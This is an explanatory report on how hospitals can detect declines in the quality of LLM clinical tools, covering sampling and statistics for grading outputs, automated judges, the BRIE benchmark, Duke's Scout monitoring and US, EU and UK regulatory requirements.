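ChatGPT made the same choice each time for all 64 repeated pairs. A model running on a local computer did so for 58 of the 64, and it also rated polycarbonate harder than steel. In a separate check, substantially rewording the task reversed three of 36 comparisons, so a hospital would have to keep the wording fixed.

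Harada ran the panel on ChatGPT in a single session in March 2026 and hasn't tested it across an update. A laboratory's glucose control contains the substance that the analyser measures in patients, but nobody has shown that the "hardness" of death is related to whether a model tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. An update could ruin that advice without changing the panel's scores. Harada accepts that the scale has no clinical validation and suggests later panels on subjects such as urgency and self-harm. For now, short patient messages with agreed answers would make a better control sample.

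### When to move to a new version

Staying on one version of a tool keeps its test results useful for as long as patients and practice stay much the same, but it also means going without improvements. A clinic that had kept Hyperscribe's older models would have missed an 11-point rise in the median score. But GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions less exactly than GPT-5.4, so the newest version isn't always the best for a particular job.

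A hospital that uses a supplier's model can't indefinitely put off deciding whether to move to a new version. Xu and Wu note that suppliers retire models on published schedules, after which customers have to move or lose access. The best time to test a replacement is while the old version is still running, because afterwards the two can't be compared side by side. If a supplier gives six months' notice, and the hospital needs two months to test the replacement, one month to correct the instructions and one month to retest, it has to start within two months of the notice. A contract can require the supplier to give that notice, and regulators' rules on planned changes may apply if the tool is a medical device.

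If a supplier is fixing a fault that produces wrong doses, waiting four months would be more dangerous than accepting the repair. The hospital could test the repaired tool on its most dangerous cases the same day, have clinicians check more of the output for a while, and complete the other tests later.

For routine updates, a hospital may reasonably skip some versions, especially of tools that advise on treatment, which take more work to test. It should then compare the new version directly with the one it currently uses. In Xu and Wu's mathematics test, performance got reliably worse on 6% of questions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on 15% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 5% for a customer who went straight from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

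## Whether a hospital can detect a decline in quality

When a supplier announces an update, the hospital knows when to test and can compare the old and new versions on the same cases. An unannounced decline is harder to detect. The hospital has to grade a random sample of outputs, grade another sample later, and decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose 2% of a tool's discharge summaries contain a serious error, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. The formula for the size of a trial works here too, with outputs in place of patients:

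outputs per period = 7.85 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

This gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per output, clinicians would spend about 95 hours grading each period. Long admissions would probably take more than five minutes each, because the grader also has to read the record.

| Change in the rate of serious errors | Outputs to grade in each period | Hours at five minutes each |
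|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 16 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 | 31 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 95 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 320 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 1,960 |

A decline that affects only some patients takes far more work to find. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, the hospital has to sample about 11,400 outputs to get 1,140 from that group. It can avoid grading the other 10,000 or so if patient records show who belongs to the group. Age and sex are easy to look up, but many records don't reliably show who has trouble reading or is homeless.

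If years of earlier grading have precisely established a normal error rate of 2%, the hospital needs to grade only about 480 new outputs to detect a doubling. The sample has to be random with or without such a baseline, because if staff grade mainly the outputs that worried someone, the measured error rate will rise whenever staff become more worried.

### A test that a hospital can rebuild from new records

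A hospital can save clinicians' time by having software write test questions from its own records and grade the answers. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built such a test, called BRIE, at Stanford and released it in September 2026. They describe it in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*. BRIE covers one common job, finding out about a patient's history when the patient is admitted to hospital.

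For each patient, an LLM (Gemini 2.5 Pro) extracts dated facts from every note written before the latest admission note. It removes duplicates, since doctors often copy text from one note to the next. Using these facts and the admission note, it writes questions that a doctor might ask when admitting the patient. The admission note helps it choose relevant questions, but each answer must be based entirely on the earlier facts. It drafts 15 questions per patient and keeps 10.

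Fifteen physicians checked 675 questions about 68 patients, two per question. They judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant, 92% of the answers consistent with the record and 90% of the answers complete. Only 73% of the questions sounded like something a clinician would naturally ask. The researchers kept 508 questions for the final test.

They then gave the questions to nine models and measured recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. The table shows the results when each model received as many of the patient's most recent notes as it could take.

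| Model | Share of reference facts in its answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 27B | about 74% each |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 Nano | 68% each |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 43% |

The models' main fault was leaving facts out. They also often added facts that weren't in the reference answer, but in a sample of 50 questions, an automated search found support in the record for 99.2% of the facts checked. When asked about one patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two episodes linked to alcohol but left out two later admissions in which an enzyme test for pancreatitis was normal. A doctor who relied on that answer might too readily assume that the patient's new stomach pain was pancreatitis again. When an answer required facts from several visits, recall was 10 to 20 percentage points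 lower, depending on how the model received the notes.

These scores make the omissions look somewhat worse than they are, because a question can have more than one good answer. Four more physicians reviewed alternative answers to 100 of the questions and accepted at least one for 87 of them. When the researchers scored each response against the accepted answer it matched best, recall rose by 12 points on average. The score also weights every fact equally, so leaving out a penicillin allergy lowers a model's score no more than leaving out the date of an old scan.

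To see whether the test could stay current, the researchers generated 1,000 new questions from admissions in 2026, two years after the latest admissions in the original set. No clinician checked the new questions. Qwen 3.5 27B had a recall of 73% on the original questions and 70% on the new ones, a difference within the researchers' five-point margin. It had the same kinds of difficulty with both sets.

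The three-point drop still matters to a hospital that wants to detect declines. The model was the same both times, so it can't have caused the drop. Skipping the clinicians' check probably didn't cause it either, because recall was also 73% on the original 675 questions before anyone removed the bad ones. The 2026 patients or notes may have been harder. A hospital that tests this year's tool on this year's questions could therefore mistake harder questions for a worse tool, unless it also runs last year's version on them.

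Tests of this kind are cheap to repeat. The study's cost figures imply that one run with Claude Opus 4.7 costs about $970 if the model reads the most recent notes, and about $140 if software first selects the 50 most relevant passages. But BRIE covers only one health system, and only adults with at least 100 earlier notes. It also can't show how a tool handles the requests clinicians type, or whether a doctor notices what is missing. To learn that, people or software must grade outputs from daily use.

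### Automated judges

An automated judge can grade thousands of outputs from daily use in the time a clinician takes to grade a few. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies of such judges. In the studies that compared them with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely across tasks. Judges may favour longer answers, fluent answers with weak reasoning, and answers from related models.

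Such preferences can create a false trend. If an update makes summaries longer, a judge that favors longer text may report an improvement that no clinician would see. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows in simulations that statistical tests on raw judge scores too often find differences that don't exist. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was greatest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". A small but consistent bias can produce a false finding because a large sample makes even a small difference look significant.

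A hospital can correct the judge by having clinicians grade a small random sample. Suppose the judge flags 3% of all outputs as seriously wrong. In the sample, clinicians find 5% wrong and the judge flags 3.5%, so the judge's rate is 1.5 points too low there. Adding 1.5 points to its overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%. In general,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate in the sample − clinicians' rate in the sample).

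Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Another way to reach the same estimate is to start with the clinicians' review, which found that 5% of the sampled outputs were wrong. The judge flagged 3.5% of that sample but 3% of outputs overall, so the sample was probably a little worse than average. Subtracting the 0.5-point difference lowers the estimate from 5% to 4.5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the uncertainty of the corrected rate, which in simpler notation is

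variance = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (h − g)²]/m.

Here p is the error rate according to the judge on the n outputs that only the judge has graded, and m is the number of outputs that clinicians have graded as well. On those m outputs, h is the error rate according to the clinicians, g is the rate according to the judge, and d is the share on which they disagree. The 95% confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

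With thousands of outputs, p(1 − p)/n is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreements between the judge and the clinicians in the clinicians' sample. The table compares two imaginary judges, each of which grades 10,000 outputs and flags 3% of them. Clinicians grade another 400 outputs and find 20 seriously wrong. Each judge flags 14 of those 400.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Clinicians' sample alone |
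|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged, out of 20 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound outputs flagged, out of 380 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Estimated error rate | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.9% to 6.1% | 2.4% to 6.6% | 2.9% to 7.1% |

Judge A makes the estimate about as precise as if clinicians had graded 730 outputs instead of 400. Judge B adds almost no precision, even though it flags the same number of outputs. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its grades and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is about 0.50 for Judge A and 0.21 for Judge B. A refinement of the method gives a weak judge less weight, so it does little harm to the estimate.

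Dorner et al. prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. They found smaller savings in practice. At best, a hospital with such a judge would have to grade about 570 outputs per period instead of 1,140 to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, which is still 48 hours of work.

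### What the correction assumes

The clinicians' sample must be random, because grading only flagged outputs can't reveal the errors the judge missed. A hospital may grade a larger share of the flagged outputs if it weights the results. Suppose clinicians grade all 300 flagged outputs and find 270 wrong, then grade a random 300 of the 9,700 unflagged ones and find 6 wrong. The 6 represent about 194 errors among the unflagged outputs, so the overall error rate is about 4.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a procedure for dividing human grading between types of response to make the confidence interval as narrow as possible.

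The correction also treats the clinicians' grades as the truth. If clinicians overlook half of the omissions, the corrected rate will leave them out too. In BRIE, two people checked whether a model's answer contained each reference fact, and they agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.61). The automated judge agreed with them almost as well (0.51 and 0.60). The judge therefore did reasonably well, but some of the measured error comes from the graders.

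The sample has to contain enough errors to show which ones the judge misses. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human grades, but 15 is far too few for rare errors. If 2% of outputs are seriously wrong, a random sample of 15 will contain none of them about three times in four.

Lastly, the judge has to make the same kinds of mistakes in the sample as in the outputs it grades alone. Suppose a hospital grades 400 outputs once and applies the 1.5-point correction every month. If the true error rate then rises from 5% to 10%, while Judge A still catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags about 0.5% of sound outputs, the judge will flag 6.5% of outputs. The corrected estimate will be 8%, which misses two-fifths of the rise.

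An older formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, handles this case better:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%, this method correctly gives 10%. But Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, it is less precise than the subtraction method when the human grades come from the same period as the outputs. It also fails if the judge's sensitivity changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction shared between models can be biased when the judge makes different errors on each, and that small human-graded samples make corrected results unstable. A supplier's update could easily change which errors a tool makes, and an update to the judge could change which ones it catches. The safest course is to have people grade a new sample in every period and after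 every change to the tool or the judge.

### Ratings, rejected answers and changes in the input

Most tools let clinicians click a thumbs up or thumbs down, which costs the hospital almost nothing. At the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, few clinicians did so once a tool became routine. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the tool, an assistant that runs on the hospital's own computers and answers questions about patients' records. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the tool to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it but left only 190 ratings, covering fewer than 1% of answers.

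At that pace the hospital gets about 36 ratings a month, and roughly half have been negative. To detect a rise in the negative share from 50% to 60%, it would need about 385 ratings in each period, and each set would take more than ten months to collect.

The ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. One physician gave a thumbs up to an answer while commenting that it had described an eye operation incorrectly. Another reported a hallucination because the tool had written that doctors were considering palliative care, which was true but had not been recorded. Physicians left no ratings for the notes the tool drafted, which made up about 15% of its uses in the pilot. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to sample conversations systematically and use automated checks.

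Similarly, at Stanford, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) collected 74,729 interactions with an LLM in the electronic health record for *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, but users had rated only 1,196 (1.6%) of them. Residents used the tool often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more readily. Unell and colleagues also point out that a user may reject a correct answer because of its style or because it doesn't fit the context.

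A change in who leaves ratings can look like a change in the tool. Suppose nurses reject 30% of the answers they rate and doctors reject 50%. If nurses' share of the ratings falls from 80% to 20%, the overall rejection rate rises from 34% to 46%, even though the tool hasn't changed. The hospital should compare rates within each profession and department.

Unell and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict which answers users would reject, based on the wording of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two LLMs would answer. The model had an AUC of 0.719 on later interactions. A hospital could use such predictions to add checks to risky requests. But they would be of little help in detecting a decline, because the model makes them before the LLM answers. If the LLM started to give worse answers to the same questions, the predicted risk would stay the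 same until enough users had complained and the researchers had retrained the model.

Software can also watch for changes in what goes into the tool, such as longer notes, a new template or more patients from one department, without any grading. Dolin and colleagues, who write only about predictive models, recommend testing for these changes separately from testing for worse performance. Under their scheme, a significant change in the data prompts a second test of whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin.

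Hospitals need to distinguish changes in a model's input from declines in its performance, because many input changes do no harm. With 10,000 notes a month, a hospital could detect a rise in the share of patients over 80 from 10% to 11.3%, which probably makes no difference to the quality of summaries. Missing a decline in performance is more dangerous than reacting to a harmless change. Monitoring inputs can't detect a changed guideline, so a hospital that tested performance only after an alarm about the data would miss the model's outdated advice.

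A model's confidence in its own output is another signal that needs no human grades. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) found that, for a model that interprets images of tissue, falling confidence was closely related to falling performance and usefully complemented checks on the images. However, a two-page summary has no single confidence score like the one that comes with a tissue classification. Confidence was also not a reliable general guide to which answers would get worse after a model update.

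These signals are best used to decide where to grade more outputs. A sudden rise in rejected answers from one clinic is a good reason to read 50 of its outputs that week, though a steady rejection rate doesn't show that quality is steady.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

A hospital that tests for a decline every month will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tool's performance never changes, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With five independent measures a month, it is 95%.

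The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. The hospital can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% by dividing the 5% among the 12 tests, so that each has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm. But detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in a single comparison would then take about 2,000 graded outputs per period instead of 1,140.

Newer methods let a hospital check as often as it likes while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this idea with corrected judge grades. Before launch, the hospital calculates an upper limit for the tool's normal error rate. In each later period, it combines the judge's grades with a few human ones and updates a lower limit for the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when

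lower limit since launch > upper limit at launch + tolerated increase.

The limits allow for repeated checks, so the total chance of a false alarm stays below a level the hospital has chosen, however long monitoring continues. This holds even if the judge is poor, although the method then takes longer to detect a real decline. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, an LLM and a telecommunications system, but not in a hospital. In these tests, it detected declines sooner than monitoring with human labels alone.

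Guarantees that make so few assumptions about the data can require many graded outputs. One standard way to set the upper limit at launch adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong and n is the number of graded outputs. With 1,140 outputs and δ = 2.5%, it adds 4 percentage points. A tool with an observed error rate of 2% would then have an upper limit of 6%, so a doubling to 4% could never trigger the alarm. Zhang and colleagues use tighter limits, but increases in rare errors are still hard to detect.

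The average error rate since launch also reacts slowly to a late decline. Suppose a tool's error rate is 2% for a year and then jumps to 6%, and the hospital tolerates an increase of one percentage point. Even if the hospital knew of every error, the average wouldn't pass 3% until the fifth month after the jump. The hospital could restart the average after each known update, but it would have to divide its allowance for false alarms among the restarts.

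### How Duke monitors its record-search tool

Duke's report on Scout, by Yeh and colleagues, describes how a large health system monitors a tool it built itself. Scout logs every task with its response, citations, cost, response time and any feedback. If Duke discovers a fault, it can identify which users saw the affected output, and it can rerun old tasks after a model change.

Users can save a set of instructions for reuse, and the checks become stricter as more people use it.

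| Who uses the saved instructions | What Duke requires |
|---|---|
| One person | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 people | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least 5 patient cases |
| About 6 to 20 people | At least 30 graded runs, also covering safety, with a central review |
| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks and audits by an automated judge |

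Requiring more evidence for tasks with more users makes sense, but the early thresholds can catch only frequent faults. With five cases, a task has to succeed in all five to exceed 85%. A task that fails 30% of the time would still pass all five about one time in six. Thirty runs without an error are better evidence, but the true error rate could still be almost 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

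The continuing automated audits apply to very little of Scout's use. By August 2026, users had saved 752 sets of instructions, but only two had been approved for the whole health system. The 752 sets accounted for 19% of tasks and averaged about 20 runs each, so most had too few runs to show a trend. More than half of all tasks used instructions that were neither saved nor repeated for another patient. A random sample from the whole log would cover these tasks too. Scout handled about 7,300 tasks a month on average, so it would be easy to find 1,140 to grade but harder to find the clinicians' time to grade them.

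Duke uses its automated judge only as a first screen, and a person confirms each finding before anyone reports it as fact. This prevents reports of errors the tool didn't make, but it doesn't catch errors the judge missed.

People found both defects described in the report by testing the tool, not by noticing a change in an error rate. Besides the faulty dose totals, Duke's developers discovered in May 2026 that one of Scout's search components could fail partway through a task. Scout could then, in principle, write an answer with no evidence behind it, because the check for evidence had already run. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before every new release. Such a rare fault might never have shown up in a monthly sample. The episode also led Duke to build an error-reporting form into Scout, because sorting informal reports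 had become too slow as use grew.

Yeh and colleagues had no complete record of incidents and didn't measure Scout's accuracy again after its earlier trial, so their report can't show whether the error rate rose or fell as the number of users grew.

### What a large and a small hospital could detect

Suppose a large hospital can spare 95 hours of clinician time each quarter to grade one tool, and a small hospital can spare five. Both have good evidence that the normal rate of serious errors is 2%. Each sets an alarm level that chance alone would reach in about 3% of quarters.

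| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs graded per quarter | 1,140 | 60 |
| Serious errors expected at the normal rate | About 23 | About 1 |
| Serious errors that trigger an alarm | 33 | 4 |
| Error rate it has an 80% chance of noticing within a quarter | 3.3% | 9% |
| Chance of seeing a new fault that affects 1 in 1,000 outputs | 68% | 6% |

The large hospital could notice a moderate decline within a few months, but it would be much less able to notice one in a smaller group of patients. For a group that makes up a tenth of its sample, it would grade about 114 outputs a quarter and would reliably notice a rise from 2% only if the rate reached about 7%. A good automated judge, used with a fresh human sample each quarter, could improve these figures, but doubling the number of human grades would probably improve them more.

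The small hospital could detect only a severe decline within a quarter. Combining a year's results would give it 240 graded outputs and an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the serious error rate to about 5%, but by then patients might have had a year of worse care. An automated judge wouldn't solve the problem, because a quarter's 60 outputs would normally contain only one or two serious errors, too few to show what the judge misses. Pooling results across tasks or with other hospitals would help detect faults that those tasks or hospitals share.

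With so few hours, the small hospital would do better to look for specific faults than to track a rate, because a single bad output can reveal a fault. It could rerun a fixed set of its most dangerous cases after every update and use the remaining time to review outputs involving a new service, a changed guideline or a group of patients missing from the original test.

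## What regulators and accreditors require

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a hospital to test every LLM on its own patients before using it. For most LLM tools, the law doesn't require anyone else to look for a decline in performance either. Existing duties depend mainly on whether the tool is legally a medical device, and most fall on the company that sells it.

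### Decision support under US device law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition, among them electronic patient records, administrative software and some clinical decision support. In slides for a public briefing, two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the four conditions that decision support must meet to be excluded:

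- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device or a pattern such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a published guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

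The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version had argued that it added conditions the statute doesn't contain, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new version is more permissive, mainly towards software that gives a single answer. The examples below come from the FDA guidance and the officials' slides.

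| What the software does | Position under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Gathers care instructions and medication needs to help a clinician write discharge papers | Not a device |
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Outside the exclusion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
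| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Recommends treatment directly to patients | Device |

Record search, note drafting and most advice to doctors can therefore fall outside medical device law. The supplier decides whether its product does, without applying to the FDA.

The guidance comes closest to addressing local fit in its fourth condition. The FDA recommends that suppliers describe the data behind a tool well enough for clinicians to judge whether those data represent their own patients. It also recommends that suppliers report validation results, including any groups in which the tool is untested or its performance varies a lot. But the guidance isn't binding, and it leaves the comparison to clinicians, who may have neither the time nor the figures to make it. The recommendation is also hard to apply to an LLM, because the developer may not disclose what text the model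 was trained on. The FDA further recommends that a tool's inputs omit nothing material, but in tests LLM summaries repeatedly leave things out.

A tool that is regulated as a medical device faces more scrutiny. Its maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it, must run a quality system, and must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the maker. Hospitals must also report serious injuries to the maker. These reporting rules don't require anyone to measure a tool's error rate, and omissions might gradually increase without ever causing an incident that staff recognize as reportable.

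Very few LLM products have gone through this process. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer over a fixed protocol, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

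### How approved change plans work

A maker that significantly changes a device normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device, lets the maker carry out changes it described in advance without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, before Congress had expressly authorized them.

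A plan has three parts: a list of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells a tool that flags urgent messages from patients. Its plan might allow retraining twice a year, require a test on 1,000 new messages from at least five clinics, and permit release only if the new version misses no more than 5% of urgent messages overall and no more than 8% in any large group of patients. The company can immediately release a version that passes. If a version fails, the company has to keep the old one or apply for permission. A plan can also let a maker adapt the device differently at different hospitals, so it is one of the few instruments in US device law that could build local testing into a product.

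Plans don't cover a change in what the device is for, so the company couldn't use this one to start suggesting treatments. They also suit LLMs poorly when another company controls the model, because the maker of a messaging tool can't list in advance what OpenAI or Google will change. It can lock a version and retest before moving to the next.

### What followed the FDA's request on real-world performance

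On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, but the request imposed no requirements. The topics included performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA also asked how people detect and deal with performance drift, including changes in a tool's inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

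An advisory committee meeting on generative AI followed in November 2025, and in August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that there were more than 500. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors mostly want developers to carry the responsibility.

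The paper is the best indication of where US device law may go. The FDA would grade each function on how far it directs or takes action and on how much harm a wrong output could do. Among the paper's examples given by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low for harm, while advice on adjusting insulin rates high even though it is only information.

Before sale, a device would undergo standard tests modelled on those used to assess medical trainees. These would cover, among other things, how well it recognizes emergencies, how it performs in different groups of patients, and whether its answers stay stable when questions are reworded. The maker would then confirm the results with real cases. One method under consideration is silent testing, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. The tests would evaluate the finished product as people will use it, not the underlying LLM.

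Once a device is on sale, its maker might have to repeat the tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for drift. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is asking how to divide this work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. The FDA is also asking how makers should detect changes to an LLM that another company supplies. One idea is to let an LLM's developer voluntarily file confidential information about the model with the FDA, which device makers could then refer to in their own applications.

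The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch examines only one version and one group of patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that this change will happen easily. The FDA has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them, and it may need new legal powers to require the monitoring. Lenz also points out that current quality rules call for new verification when a maker changes the design, but an LLM product's performance can drift without any distinct change.

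Replacing an earlier study with monitoring makes sense only if the monitoring can find what the study would have found. Detecting a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4% takes over a thousand graded outputs per period, so a condition that requires only "sample-based review" could be met with a sample too small to detect it. Covington expects that formal policy could be months or years away.

### The repeal of federal model cards

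Tools outside device law had one federal transparency rule. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, a disclosure often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among these facts the tool's intended patients, known limits and training data, and how the maker had validated it and would maintain and monitor it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

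The rule's definition of a predictive tool included an LLM that made recommendations, if the electronic health record vendor supplied it. The card describing each tool had an entry for how well it worked on local data. But the rule required suppliers to disclose information about the tool but not to test it, so a supplier with no local results could mark the entry as unavailable.

ONC finalized the repeal on 26 October 2026 in a rule known as HTI-5, which removes 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule is much narrower than the December 2025 proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), but it still removes the AI model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). It takes effect on 27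 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

A hospital can still demand the same 31 facts in its contract, but it can no longer get them without negotiating. This matters most to hospitals with little bargaining power.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers hospitals' use of AI, whether or not the FDA regulates the tool. It encourages hospitals to look for validation relevant to their own patients before adopting a tool, and to monitor most closely the tools most directly involved in care decisions. Digital Health Insights' *Joint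 Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) also mentions continuing quality monitoring and the reporting of risks, adverse events and biases.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring, evaluating and validating safety and performance; and transparency, education and training. Reviewers may look for written policies on which uses of AI the hospital permits, or a plan for finding and correcting bias. At about the same time, CHAI released playbooks on eight subjects, including managing outside suppliers and overseeing a tool throughout its life.

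The certification applies to organizations. As the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains, it doesn't evaluate AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for validating and monitoring its tools, which is useful because most hospitals lack one when a supplier changes a model. Certification doesn't show that the hospital's discharge-summary tool works on its patients. A hospital could have an excellent written policy and still grade too few outputs to notice a decline. Certification is voluntary, and declining it doesn't cost a hospital its ordinary accreditation.

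### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prediction or treatment. It does not cover software that only stores records, passes them on or performs a simple search. The regulation has no general exclusion for advice that a doctor can review, so software that ranks treatments is normally a device in Europe even when it is exempt from device law in the United States.

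Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. For devices in class IIa and above, an independent assessor called a notified body must examine the maker's evidence before sale. The evidence must suit the device's intended patients, but the maker doesn't have to test the device at each hospital. After sale, the maker must collect and analyse data on performance and safety for as long as the device is in use, write periodic safety reports, and report serious incidents. The maker must also tell the notified body about significant changes.

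A hospital that builds a device for its own use can avoid most of these duties, but it must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs and review its experience using the device. If the assistant that Saint-Luc in Brussels runs on its own computers began to recommend treatments, the hospital would probably have to meet these conditions.

The EU's AI Act adds a second layer. It treats AI in devices that need a notified body as high-risk. The duties for such products were to start in August 2027, but an amendment agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. When they apply, they will come closer to a legal duty of local fit than anything in US law:

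- The supplier's training and test data must take account of the places and settings in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.
- The supplier must monitor performance throughout the system's life.
- The hospital must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.
- Where the hospital controls the input, it must make sure that the input is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.
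- If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using it.

Even these duties don't specify a sample size, an error limit or how often to test. They may also change before they take effect, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt medical devices from most of the act's direct requirements and rely on device law instead. Since August 2025, however, the act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on those models. The FDA is considering only a voluntary arrangement for this.

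### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain under rules from 2002. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Under the older British classification, the makers of many software devices can still declare for themselves that a product meets the requirements. Since June 2025, stricter monitoring rules have required makers to have a plan for collecting data on each device in use and to report serious incidents sooner.

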